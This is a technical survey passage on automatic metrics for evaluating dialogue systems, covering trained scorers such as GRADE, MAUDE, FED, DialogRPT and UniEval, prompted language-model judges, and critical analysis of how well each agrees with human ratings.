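USR, DEB and MDD-Eval learn mostly by telling right replies from wrong ones. Other researchers have trained metrics on links between topics, people's reactions to a reply, and yes/no questions about one quality at a time. More recently, many have asked a general language model for a rating instead of training a metric.

### Topic links and damaged replies

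Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, started from the idea that the topics of a coherent conversation lie close together. Their metric, also called GRADE, has two branches. One runs BERT over the context and the reply. The other extracts keywords from both and looks them up in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts and the relations between them. It links each context keyword to each reply keyword with the weight

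weight = 1 / (number of steps on the shortest ConceptNet path between them)

If "break-in" is one step from "burglar" and four from "museum", the weights are 1 and 0.25. A graph neural network then updates each keyword's vector using the keywords linked to it, giving closer ones more weight, and averages the results. A small final network turns the outputs of both branches into a score between 0 and 1.

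GRADE is trained with the same kind of margin loss as RUBER, with a margin of 0.1, but its wrong replies resemble the right one. Half are utterances that share words with the true reply, and half are utterances with similar vectors. Using random wrong replies instead lowered GRADE's average correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog from 0.281 to 0.215. Removing the graph lowered it less, to 0.254.

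The graph can't help with a reply that has no keywords, such as "I will do." Huang and colleagues also show a reply that got a high score because its topics matched, even though it suited an earlier turn and not the latest one. Path length ignores the type of relation. ConceptNet links opposites as well as related things, so a contradiction may look like a smooth change of topic.

The margin loss also doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. The loss is zero when a true reply scores 0.55 and a wrong one 0.40, and also when they score 0.95 and 0.10. Huang and colleagues call this a limitation because human raters use an absolute scale, while GRADE learns only to rank replies.

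*Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduces MAUDE, a metric trained on PersonaChat to score true replies near 1 and wrong replies near 0. Some of the wrong replies are true replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Others are fluent but taken from elsewhere, such as a random utterance or a machine-written reply to another context. Back-translated true replies count as right, so the training data includes examples of the same meaning in different words. MAUDE encodes each utterance separately and runs a recurrent network over the sequence, so the order of the turns can affect the score.

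MDD-Eval uses many of the same alterations as MAUDE but has a teacher model label the results. MAUDE labels them by how they were made, so a shuffled reply such as "Away someone I right will send" always counts as wrong. This avoids a teacher model's mistakes but can mislabel good replies. For example, dropping "right away" from "I will send someone right away" leaves a good reply that MAUDE labels 0.

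On held-out PersonaChat conversations, MAUDE scored true replies 0.87 higher than versions with repeated words and 0.73 higher than shuffled versions, but only 0.29 higher than random utterances. It therefore detects repetition and shuffling much better than irrelevance. Even the large gaps are weak evidence of robustness, because the test used the same kinds of damage as the training.

### Reactions to a reply

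A listener's next remark often reveals what they thought of the last one. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, built a metric called FED on this idea. It uses DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, without any further training. For each of eighteen qualities, the researchers wrote up to four approving follow-ups and one to four complaints. The score for a quality is

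FED = Σ log P(p<sub>i</sub> | c, r) − Σ log P(n<sub>j</sub> | c, r)

Here c is the context, r is the reply, the p<sub>i</sub> are the approving follow-ups and the n<sub>j</sub> are the complaints. P is the probability that DialoGPT would produce a given follow-up next.

The follow-ups used to judge how interesting a reply is include the approving "Wow! Very interesting." and the complaint "That's really boring." Suppose their log probabilities are −9 and −14 after the fact about Space Jam, and −12 and −13 after "That's true. I agree." Using only these two follow-ups, the first reply scores −9 + 14 = 5 and the second scores −12 + 13 = 1.

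Some qualities, such as relevance, have no approving follow-ups because people rarely praise a reply for them. A reply then scores high whenever the complaints are improbable. A question such as "What is your address?" could benefit, because the next turn is most likely to be an answer and any other remark, including a complaint, is improbable. The formula also sums over the follow-ups without averaging, so qualities with more follow-ups will tend to have more variable scores and count for more when Mehri and Eskenazi average the qualities into an overall score.

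FED is weakest on faults that Reddit users seldom mention. They often call a comment boring but rarely call it inconsistent with something said earlier. With the largest fine-tuned DialoGPT, FED's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for interest and 0.12 for consistency. For most qualities of a single reply, including interest and engagement, FED gives DialoGPT only the reply, so an interesting remark scores the same even if it doesn't fit the earlier conversation.

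*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces DialogRPT, a metric trained on people's reactions to Reddit comments. It learns from three numbers for each comment. Width is the number of direct replies, Depth is the length of the longest chain of replies below the comment, and Updown is upvotes minus downvotes. A comment with 17 upvotes, 3 downvotes and three direct replies, one of which got a reply, has a Width of 3, a Depth of 2 and an Updown of 14.

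The raw numbers are a poor guide to quality, because early comments and comments in busy forums attract more of everything. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, where one had clearly more feedback. A separate model for each of the three numbers reads the context and reply and outputs a raw score h. The loss and the final score are

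loss = −ln [e<sup>h⁺</sup> / (e<sup>h⁺</sup> + e<sup>h⁻</sup>)]

s = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−h</sup>)

where h⁺ belongs to the reply with more feedback and h⁻ to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between them. Raw scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31, and so do −3 and −4, but the final scores are 0.88 and 0.73 in one case and 0.05 and 0.02 in the other. Training doesn't settle which of these is right. The scores are therefore safer for ranking replies to one context than for comparing replies to different contexts.

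Both comments in a pair really did answer the same comment, so these models get no practice at detecting irrelevance. When Gao and colleagues used them to pick a true reply over a random one, they were right 51% to 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers therefore trained another model to tell human replies from random ones and from DialoGPT's output. The combined score multiplies its output, s<sub>human</sub>, by a weighted sum:

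DialogRPT = s<sub>human</sub> × (s<sub>Updown</sub> + 0.48 s<sub>Depth</sub> − 0.50 s<sub>Width</sub>)

The weights come from 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. For each pair, five people chose the reply they would rather send or receive. The table applies the weights to five replies that Gao and colleagues scored for the context "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). It leaves out s<sub>human</sub>, which they don't give for these replies.

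| Reply | Width | Depth | Updown | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me too! | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.18 |
| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 | 0.35 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.348 | 0.36 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.332 | 0.26 |
| Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it. | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

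The request for a review paper has the highest Width score but ranks below a plain statement of enthusiasm. Gao and colleagues interpret Width's negative weight as a preference for replies that don't address too broad an audience. The weight may not reflect such a preference, because Width and Depth correlate at 0.86 on Reddit, and a regression on two such similar inputs can easily give them opposite signs.

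Votes also come from an audience, not from the person in the conversation. "At least they left you the phone" might get many votes in a forum thread about burglaries, but it would be a terrible reply from a dispatcher. The scores can also depend on features unrelated to quality. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, cite a case in which starting replies with "teacher:" raised the scores.

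### Yes/no questions

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, trained a single model, UniEval, to score several qualities. They started from T5, a language model that reads one text and writes another, and trained it to answer questions such as "Is this a natural response in the dialogue?" The score is

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

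If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75.

Zhong and colleagues first trained T5 on about 186,000 yes/no examples from existing tasks, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. For dialogue, they then made 30,000 examples for each quality from Topical-Chat, half with the answer "Yes" and half with "No".

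| Quality | "Yes" example | "No" example |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | True reply | True reply with a few words repeated, deleted or shuffled |
| Coherence | True reply | True reply from another conversation |
| Groundedness (use of the supplied fact) | Paraphrase of a sentence from the fact | Sentence from a different fact |
| Engagingness | True reply | Reply that a small DialoGPT wrote after only one sentence of context |

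Zhong and colleagues train the model on one quality at a time, mixing in a fifth of the earlier data so that it doesn't lose what it has learned. Training on all the qualities at once made some scores worse. A developer can also ask the model about a quality that was not in the training data. When Zhong and colleagues did this with understandability, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with human ratings.

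Each score depends on how well the synthetic errors represent real ones. The coherence examples use random negatives, so they don't train the model to reject a wrong reply that stays on topic. The "Yes" examples for groundedness are restated facts, not turns in a conversation, so a reply that only reads out the fact should score well. The engagingness examples could teach the model to recognise one small dialogue model's style. Zhong and colleagues also admit that some labels are wrong, since deleting a few unimportant words may do no harm.

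UniEval computes engagingness by scoring each sentence separately and adding up the results, because Zhong and colleagues define engagingness as the total amount of interesting material. Three dull sentences that score 0.4 each therefore total 1.2, more than a single sentence that scores 0.9. The total has no upper limit, so a system can raise its score by adding sentences.

### What "engaging" means

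GRADE has no score for engagingness. The other metrics use the word, or a close relative, for different things.

| Metric | What people rated or did | What the metric computes |
|---|---|---|
| USR | Rated a reply from dull to very interesting | Probability that the reply belongs to this context and not another |
| MAUDE | Rated how much they enjoyed a whole conversation | Average score of the replies in the conversation |
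| FED | Rated a reply as interesting and, separately, as engaging | Likelihood of approving follow-ups compared with complaints |
| DialogRPT | Voted on a comment or answered it | Scores for votes, number of answers and length of the discussion |
| UniEval | The same ratings of interest as USR, under the name "engagingness" | Sum of "Yes" scores over the sentences |

The same reply can score well under one of these definitions and badly under another. A rater would probably find "When was this break-in?" dull, but it suits few other contexts, so its USR context score should be high. Few people would upvote it, but it invites an answer, which raises its score from DialogRPT's Width and Depth models.

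It also matters whether raters judge a reply or a whole conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi collected both kinds of rating for Meena, a Google chatbot, and for people chatting in its place. Meena's replies averaged 2.58 out of 3 for interest, and the people's averaged 2.35. But when raters judged whole conversations, they gave the people 4.60 out of 5 overall and Meena 4.11. Averaging the ratings of single replies would have ranked Meena first. Sinha and colleagues average MAUDE's reply scores in this way to compare them with people's enjoyment of a conversation, so even if MAUDE scored every reply accurately, the average might not predict enjoyment.

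### Asking a language model for a rating

A prompted judge needs no training data for dialogue evaluation. A developer gives a general language model the context, the reply and an instruction such as "Rate the relevance of this reply from 1 to 5." The developer can score a different quality by changing the instruction.

With direct rating, the score is the number the model writes. Since there are only five possible values, ties are common, and they can hide differences that are obvious to people. *CausalScore* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a caller asks how much a flat costs to rent. GPT-4 gave each of three machine-written replies a 1 for relevance. People comparing the replies in pairs gave "I don't know yet, but it's a lot of money" 8 points out of a possible 9, and "It looks nice. Would you like to see it?" 2.

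Weighted rating uses the probabilities that the model assigned to all five numbers before it wrote one:

S = Σ v · P(v), for v = 1 to 5

Here P(v) is the probability of the number v. The table shows made-up probabilities for two replies to the burglary call.

| Reply | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Direct | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the perpetrator still inside the house? | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
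| When was this break-in? | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.50 |

The most likely number is 4 in both rows, so direct rating gives a tie. The weighted scores differ because the model gave 5 almost as much probability as 4 for the first reply, but put nearly half of its probability on numbers below 4 for the second.

Weighting can also reverse the order of two replies. Suppose a model gives one reply probabilities of 0.4 for a rating of 1, 0.1 for 3 and 0.5 for 4, and gives another reply a 3 with certainty. The first reply has the higher direct rating, 4, but the lower weighted score, 0.4 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.7. That score reflects probability split mainly between 1 and 4, not a judgment that the reply is mediocre.

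The formula also works only if the five probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 5 a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 to words that aren't numbers, S is only 3.5, lower than either rating. Dividing by 0.8 corrects it to about 4.4.

Weighted scores are finer than direct ratings, but they don't always match people's ratings better. Vasselli and colleagues compared the two methods using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. With GPT-4, direct ratings matched people's overall ratings slightly better, at 0.56 against 0.53 on DailyDialog and 0.62 against 0.59 on Topical-Chat. For groundedness the gap was large, at 0.53 against 0.13. Weighting helped in some cases, such as relevance on DailyDialog, where it raised Llama 2's correlation from 0.37 to 0.48. A developer therefore has to test both methods on the model and quality being evaluated. Weighting also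 requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

### Scorers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat prompted judges as the main alternative to human raters, but older scorers remain in use. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, had two people and two prompted judges, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate replies from 1 to 5 and rank the three replies to each context. Ranking forces a choice between replies that would otherwise get the same rating. Zhang and Traum recommend replacing the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE with prompted judges, and observe that many dialogue papers still rely on word overlap. They also suggest FED's fluency score. Their comparison covers only 20 conversations, which is weak support for a general recommendation.

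Some researchers still train specialised metrics. Feng and colleagues published CausalScore at a conference in January 2025. It measures only relevance, by estimating how strongly a reply depends on each earlier utterance. People marked which utterances had prompted the reply in 2,444 examples, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers built on RoBERTa. One estimates the probability that a reply depends on a given utterance. The other estimates whether it still does once a second utterance is known. CausalScore keeps the utterances that the first classifier puts above 0.5 and computes

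CausalScore = ½ (mean of p(c<sub>i</sub>, r) + mean of p(c<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>j</sub>, r))

where c<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> are different utterances from that set and each p is a classifier's probability of dependence.

When the researchers trained the second classifier to treat the two latest utterances as the causes, instead of using the human labels, its correlation with relevance judgements on one corpus fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

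The formula doesn't quite match the idea behind it, however. Feng and colleagues argue that a reply with more causal links to the conversation is more relevant, but they average the link scores instead of adding them. In the first half of the formula, a reply linked to three utterances at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 gets 0.80, while a reply linked to only one at 0.95 gets 0.95. The second half uses pairs of linked utterances, so it is undefined when there is only one, and the software has to supply a value. CausalScore also doesn't measure whether a reply is sensible. In the example about the flat, a reply that put the rent at $6,487,258 scored 0.583, close to the human reply's 0.611.

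A newer metric dispenses with both training and judges. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, score how much new and relevant information a whole conversation supplies. They split each answer into sentences and use an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector. In simplified form, each sentence adds

gain = ½ ln(1 + w · u)

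Here w measures how similar the sentence is to the user's question, and u is the remaining uncertainty in the direction of the sentence's vector. Suppose someone asks how to secure a house after a burglary, and w and u both start at 1. "Change the locks" adds 0.35. This sentence halves the uncertainty in its direction, so repeating it adds only 0.20, and a second repetition adds 0.14. Advice about alarms adds another 0.35 if its vector points in an unrelated direction. A sentence with no similarity to the question adds nothing.

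He and colleagues compared this metric only with prompted judges, whereas Feng and colleagues had also included trained metrics such as GRADE. The metric picked the conversation that people preferred in 84% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, while six prompted judges did so in 72% to 82%. It scored 100 pairs in 86 seconds, and the judges took 132 to 633 seconds. The judges were models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

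The gain can never be negative, so an extra sentence can't lower the score even if it contradicts an earlier one. In the researchers' tests, padding answers with irrelevant or repeated text barely changed the scores, but adding new, relevant text raised them a great deal. He and colleagues don't claim to measure factual accuracy, safety, coherence or style, so a clear and accurate conversation can score lower than a rambling one that covers more ground.

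## Agreement with human ratings

### USR's rating study

Mehri and Eskenazi tested USR on replies to 60 contexts from Topical-Chat and 60 from PersonaChat. Each Topical-Chat context had six replies, for a total of 360: the original, one that a person wrote for the study, and four that a single dialogue model produced under different settings for choosing words. Each PersonaChat context had five replies, for a total of 300, with two from people as before and one from each of three dialogue models. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies on the five qualities and on overall quality, with three raters per reply.

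The metric results exclude the original replies, which METEOR and similar metrics use as the gold replies. The table gives turn-level Spearman correlations with overall quality for the remaining 300 and 240 replies. The last row is the average correlation between two raters.

| | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| USR, fluency score only | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| USR, context score only | 0.41 | 0.61 |
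| USR, fact score only | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Two raters | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the Spearman and Pearson headings, so it lists METEOR's Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat as 0.34. Yeh and colleagues recomputed it and got 0.39, which matches the appendix. USR's Pearson correlation on PersonaChat is 0.47. The abstract gives 0.48, which is the Pearson correlation of the context score alone.

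USR's lead over METEOR on Topical-Chat is only 0.03. With 300 replies, the 95% confidence interval around USR's correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.32 to 0.51, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On PersonaChat, USR is well ahead of METEOR, but its context score alone does much better than the full metric. Adding a fluency score that hardly correlates with the ratings there made the result worse.

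The gap between USR and people is larger than the last row suggests. That row compares one rater with another, whereas researchers normally compare a metric with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy. If two equally reliable raters correlate at r, a further rater should correlate with the average of k raters at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 3, this gives about 0.80 for Topical-Chat and 0.75 for PersonaChat, which are the right figures to compare with USR's 0.42 and 0.41.

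The choice of replies also helps the metrics. The new human replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 on both corpora, while the dialogue models averaged between 2.29 and 3.47. A metric could therefore get a respectable correlation just by separating human replies from machine ones, even if it couldn't separate good machine replies from bad ones, which is mostly what developers need it to do.

USR's worst result is for interest on PersonaChat, where its correlation with the human ratings was 0.02. Two raters correlated at 0.43, so the ratings weren't just noise. USR may have failed because a metric that mainly rewards fitting the context will rank some dialogue models in the wrong order for interest. The model rated most interesting (2.56 out of 3) scored only 2.18 for maintaining context, while the one rated best for maintaining context (2.49) scored 2.29 for interest. The fluency score also hurt the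 result, since it correlated with interest at −0.10.

USR also had an advantage in this test, because Mehri and Eskenazi describe no held-out replies for fitting its weights or choosing a sub-score for each quality. The choice of sub-scores probably helped more than the five weights did, because it removed the useless fact score on PersonaChat. Still, the released version reached 0.50 without this advantage when Yeh and colleagues ran it on 600 ConvAI2 replies that other researchers had collected and rated. It did far worse on some other corpora.

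### Rankings of a few systems

Mehri and Eskenazi report a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0 on both corpora. A random ordering would reach this correlation once in 120 tries with the five systems on Topical-Chat and once in 24 with the four on PersonaChat. One of the "systems" is also the person who wrote the new replies, and it is easy for a metric to rank this person first. The metric then needs only to order the rest, and a random ordering of those would be correct once in 24 tries on Topical-Chat and once in six on PersonaChat.

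A perfect score is even less surprising because the paper compares 17 metrics. If each ordered four systems at random, the probability that at least one would order them perfectly is 1 − (23/24)<sup>17</sup>, or about 51%. Mehri and Eskenazi write that USR significantly outperforms all other metrics at this level on both corpora, but F-1 ties with it on PersonaChat.

The human ranking is fragile too. On Topical-Chat, two settings of the dialogue model averaged 2.40 and 2.39 for overall quality, so a few different ratings would have reversed their order. Yeh and colleagues recomputed USR's result and got 0.9, the value that a single swap of neighbouring systems produces. METEOR and BLEU-2 also score 0.9 there.

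The test is much harder with more systems. Yeh and colleagues used entries from two research competitions, DSTC6 and DSTC9, one with 11 systems and the other with 20. USR's system-level correlations were 0.15 and 0.13, neither significantly different from zero. (The paper lists 11 systems for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but the correlations it marks as significant only make sense if those counts are swapped.) Other metrics did better, with GRADE reaching 0.61 on DSTC6 and FlowScore, which tracks how information develops over a conversation, reaching 0.90 on DSTC9. Mehri and Eskenazi themselves advise developers to use USR to choose between versions of a model, not to claim that one method beats another.

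Sai and colleagues had the same small-sample problem with DEB. They took 100 contexts from the DailyDialog++ test set and generated replies with three recurrent networks and two sizes of DialoGPT. Fifteen computer science graduates rated from 0 to 3 how human-like each reply was, considering fluency and coherence, with five raters per reply.

DEB's turn-level Spearman correlation was 0.52, against 0.26 for the large version of RUBER. It fell to 0.30 without the Reddit training and to 0.34 without fine-tuning on DailyDialog++. The test suited DEB because Sai and colleagues had also fine-tuned all five dialogue systems on DailyDialog++, so the replies resembled the conversations DEB had been fine-tuned on.

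At the system level, DEB's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.70, with a p-value of 0.18. Of the 120 possible orderings of five systems, 14 give a correlation at least that high. The Pearson correlation was 0.97, but with only five systems, a gap between a weak group and a strong group can produce most of that correlation. Sai and colleagues write that "in hindsight" such figures are not very informative, and that they included them only for completeness, as earlier work had.

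### Results by type of system and by quality

Most metric developers had chosen their own test data, which made their results hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on the same ten datasets. USR, DEB, GRADE and USL-H did best on single replies. USL-H resembles USR but adds a model that checks whether a reply is a valid, grammatical utterance.

The type of dialogue system made a large difference. A generative system writes its reply, while a retrieval system picks one from a set of existing utterances. The table gives turn-level Spearman correlations for each.

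| Metric | Generative systems | Retrieval systems |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| USR | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| USL-H | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DEB | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| GRADE | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| FlowScore | 0.22 | −0.05 |

Yeh and colleagues suggest that the reason is that generated replies are longer and more complex. Another likely reason is that retrieval systems make the kind of error that metrics trained on response selection learn to catch. A retrieved reply is usually a fluent sentence written by a person, so its only likely fault is that it doesn't fit the conversation. Generated replies can also be vague, repetitive or self-contradictory. Modern chatbots are generative, so the first column is more relevant.

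Correlations also depend on how much the replies differ in quality. On a DailyDialog set that mixes human replies with those of a simple recurrent network, USR had a correlation of 0.64, GRADE 0.62 and DEB 0.58. On single replies from the FED data, which come from people and the stronger chatbots Meena and Mitsuku, the same metrics had correlations of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.19. The FED contexts are also much longer, at about twelve utterances instead of one, which may explain part of the difference. Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics get worse as the context grows, although DEB's results changed little.

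Results for a single quality can be just as unstable. When people rated whether DailyDialog replies were coherent with the context, GRADE's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, DEB's at 0.66 and USR's at 0.65. But GRADE and USR correlated poorly with ratings of coherence for whole FED conversations. The two sets of raters may have understood "coherent" differently, and judging a whole conversation is a different task from judging a single reply. For the overall quality of FED conversations, USR's correlation was 0.06, DEB's 0.01 and GRADE's −0.07. DynaEval, a metric trained to tell well-formed conversations from damaged ones, reached 0.55.

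Yeh and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of all their metrics. This simple average had a correlation of 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on PersonaChat, higher than USR's 0.42 on each. On a third set, of DailyDialog replies, its correlation was only 0.15, while DEB alone had 0.36. Averaging helps when the metrics make different mistakes, but it also combines good metrics with bad ones, which weakens the good metrics' contribution.

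### Length, perplexity and copied words

A metric can agree with human ratings for the wrong reason. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) give an extreme example in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. If half of the test replies were professional writing and the rest were ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would agree with human ratings extremely well. They call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with the ratings in the test data but wouldn't in a carefully constructed test.

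Their candidates for dialogue were the length of the reply and its perplexity under GPT-2, which is high when the wording is unusual. Neither depends on the context. On Topical-Chat, a simple combination of the two correlated with human ratings significantly better than DialogRPT, MAUDE or USL-H did. It came close to the best of these metrics on PersonaChat, and perplexity alone did so on DailyDialog. The metrics often followed these features more closely than they followed people:

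| Metric | Corpus | Correlation with ratings | With length | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | PersonaChat | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| USL-H | Topical-Chat | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| MAUDE | Topical-Chat | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| DialogRPT | Topical-Chat | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

Durmus and colleagues also examined groundedness, or whether a reply agrees with a supplied text. A simple measure of how much of the reply was copied from that text matched people's judgements better than USL-H or a metric built to assess groundedness did.

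These results show that a correlation of 0.3 or so is no evidence that a metric understands the conversation. They don't show that the metrics measure nothing else. Testing that requires a partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that a feature s can account for:

r<sub>mh·s</sub> = (r<sub>mh</sub> − r<sub>ms</sub>r<sub>hs</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>ms</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>hs</sub>²))

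Here m is the metric and h is the human rating. On PersonaChat, USL-H correlates at 0.50 with the ratings and at 0.47 with the combination of length and perplexity. If that combination correlated at 0.45 with the ratings, the partial correlation would be 0.37, so most of USL-H's agreement with the ratings would remain. Length can also be a legitimate sign of quality, since a longer reply has more room to say something interesting.

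The practical risk is that a metric will misjudge which of two good systems is better. Durmus and colleagues showed this using ratings of 16 systems that summarize news articles. A trained metric for factual accuracy picked the better of two systems 80% of the time, but only 38% of the time among systems that were accurate without copying much, which are the ones worth choosing between. Durmus and colleagues did not test USR or DEB, which may have the same problem.

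### Prompted language models

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) compared 30 language models as judges on 12 datasets, six of single replies and six of whole conversations. They asked ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 for ratings from 1 to 5 and averaged five attempts. For the 28 open models, they used yes/no questions and UniEval's formula. The open models therefore differ from the other two in scoring method as well as ability.

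Training a model to follow instructions greatly improved its agreement with human ratings. Averaged over five qualities of single replies, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.08 for LLaMA-7B and 0.33 for Alpaca-7B, which is the same model with instruction training. ChatGPT had the highest average, 0.55.

Many of the labels, however, came from GPT-4. Few of the datasets had human ratings for every quality, and Zhang and colleagues saved money by having GPT-4 fill the gaps. It supplied every label for five of the six conversation datasets, and the specificity labels for five of the six reply datasets. The researchers also give results for human labels alone, which are often much lower:

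| Judge | Specificity, all labels | Specificity, human labels | Interest, all labels | Interest, human labels | Overall quality, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-13B (open model) | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.34 | – | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Some of the drop may come from the change of datasets, because the human labels for specificity all belong to one set of 375 replies. But language models' ratings probably also agree more closely with GPT-4's than with people's. Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's labels would rank the judges in the same order as human labels. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 for overall quality but only at 0.55 for specificity, the quality for which the researchers relied on GPT-4 most.

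GPT-4 agreed best with human ratings on most qualities. Its correlation with human ratings of a reply's overall quality averaged 0.68 over six datasets, well above what USR or DEB reached in their developers' own tests. For the overall quality of whole conversations, the correlation was 0.74, but this comes from a single set of 125 conversations. For several models, the average of their ratings of separate qualities agreed with people's overall ratings better than the overall rating they gave when asked directly. The gain was small for ChatGPT (0.56 against 0.54) and larger for some weaker models.

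### The DSTC12 competition

Smaller judges did badly in DSTC12, a 2025 competition. The task, described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was to score whole conversations on ten qualities using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Students held the 120 test conversations in late 2024 with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and then rated their own conversations.

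The organisers' own baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a simple prompt, came first with an average Spearman correlation of 0.17. The best entries from the two teams got 0.15 and 0.14. These figures overstate the agreement because the organisers averaged absolute values, in case a team had reversed a scale by mistake. One entry ranked conversations backwards for skill, with a correlation of −0.22, but this counted as +0.22. With the signs kept, the averages are 0.12 for the baseline, 0.06 for the first team and 0.09 for the second, which puts the second team ahead of the first.

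Each of the three had its highest or second-highest correlation with human ratings on overall quality (0.38, 0.31 and 0.31), and all three correlated negatively on skill. Mendonça and colleagues also found that every automatic scorer favoured Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked much lower.

Poor ratings may explain part of this. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), who entered as the first team, observe in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* that each conversation had only one rating and that the scales changed between the training and test data. Relevance was rated from 0 to 100 in the training data, although most ratings lay between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test data. For relevance, their regression model's correlation with the human ratings was 0.79 on validation data and −0.10 on the test set. If some raters in the training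 data used a ten-point scale and others a hundred-point one, the model could have scored well on validation data by learning to recognise which group had rated a conversation. With ratings like these, a low score for a judge is weak evidence of how well it would agree with careful raters.

### Comparisons from 2026

Results for newer judges range from very close agreement with human ratings to little or none. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of speech models that converse with several people at once, the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 100 samples. Its Spearman correlations with human scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 on three groups of criteria. In *StoryMI* (2026), a study of machine-written therapy conversations, prompted judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method.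 The human raters agreed well with each other on adherence (kappa of 0.79), so vague criteria can't explain the judges' failure there.

Agreement in *MultiTalk* may be high partly because the sample pooled replies from five models. If some of those models were much worse than others, a judge could do well just by telling the weak models from the strong ones. *StoryMI* required subtler judgements. Results for conversations with coding agents fell between the two. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence over 360 conversations. This measure counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

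Studies of everyday conversation use small samples. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged 50 samples from DailyDialog. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, and above 0.5 for semantic similarity and completeness of information. With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, so the difference between the criteria is uncertain. Zhang and Traum found very high correlations between human and prompted judges, and call the two "statistically indistinguishable" because a significance test found no difference. With 20 conversations, however, such a test would detect only a large difference.

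A high correlation also does not mean that a judge gives the same ratings as people. If people rate three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but each of the judge's ratings is two points too high. This does not affect how the replies are ranked, but it could lead a developer who releases a system once its average rating passes 4 to release it too early. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models for both correlation and agreement with human ratings. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

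Ratings can also agree closely when their correlation is undefined. In a study of Japanese medical conversations, *EmplifAI* (2026) found that some criteria received only perfect ratings. Correlation could not be calculated for these criteria because its formula divides by the spread of the scores, which was zero, so the study reported the average difference between the ratings instead. This will happen more often as dialogue systems improve, unless researchers use finer scales or harder conversations.

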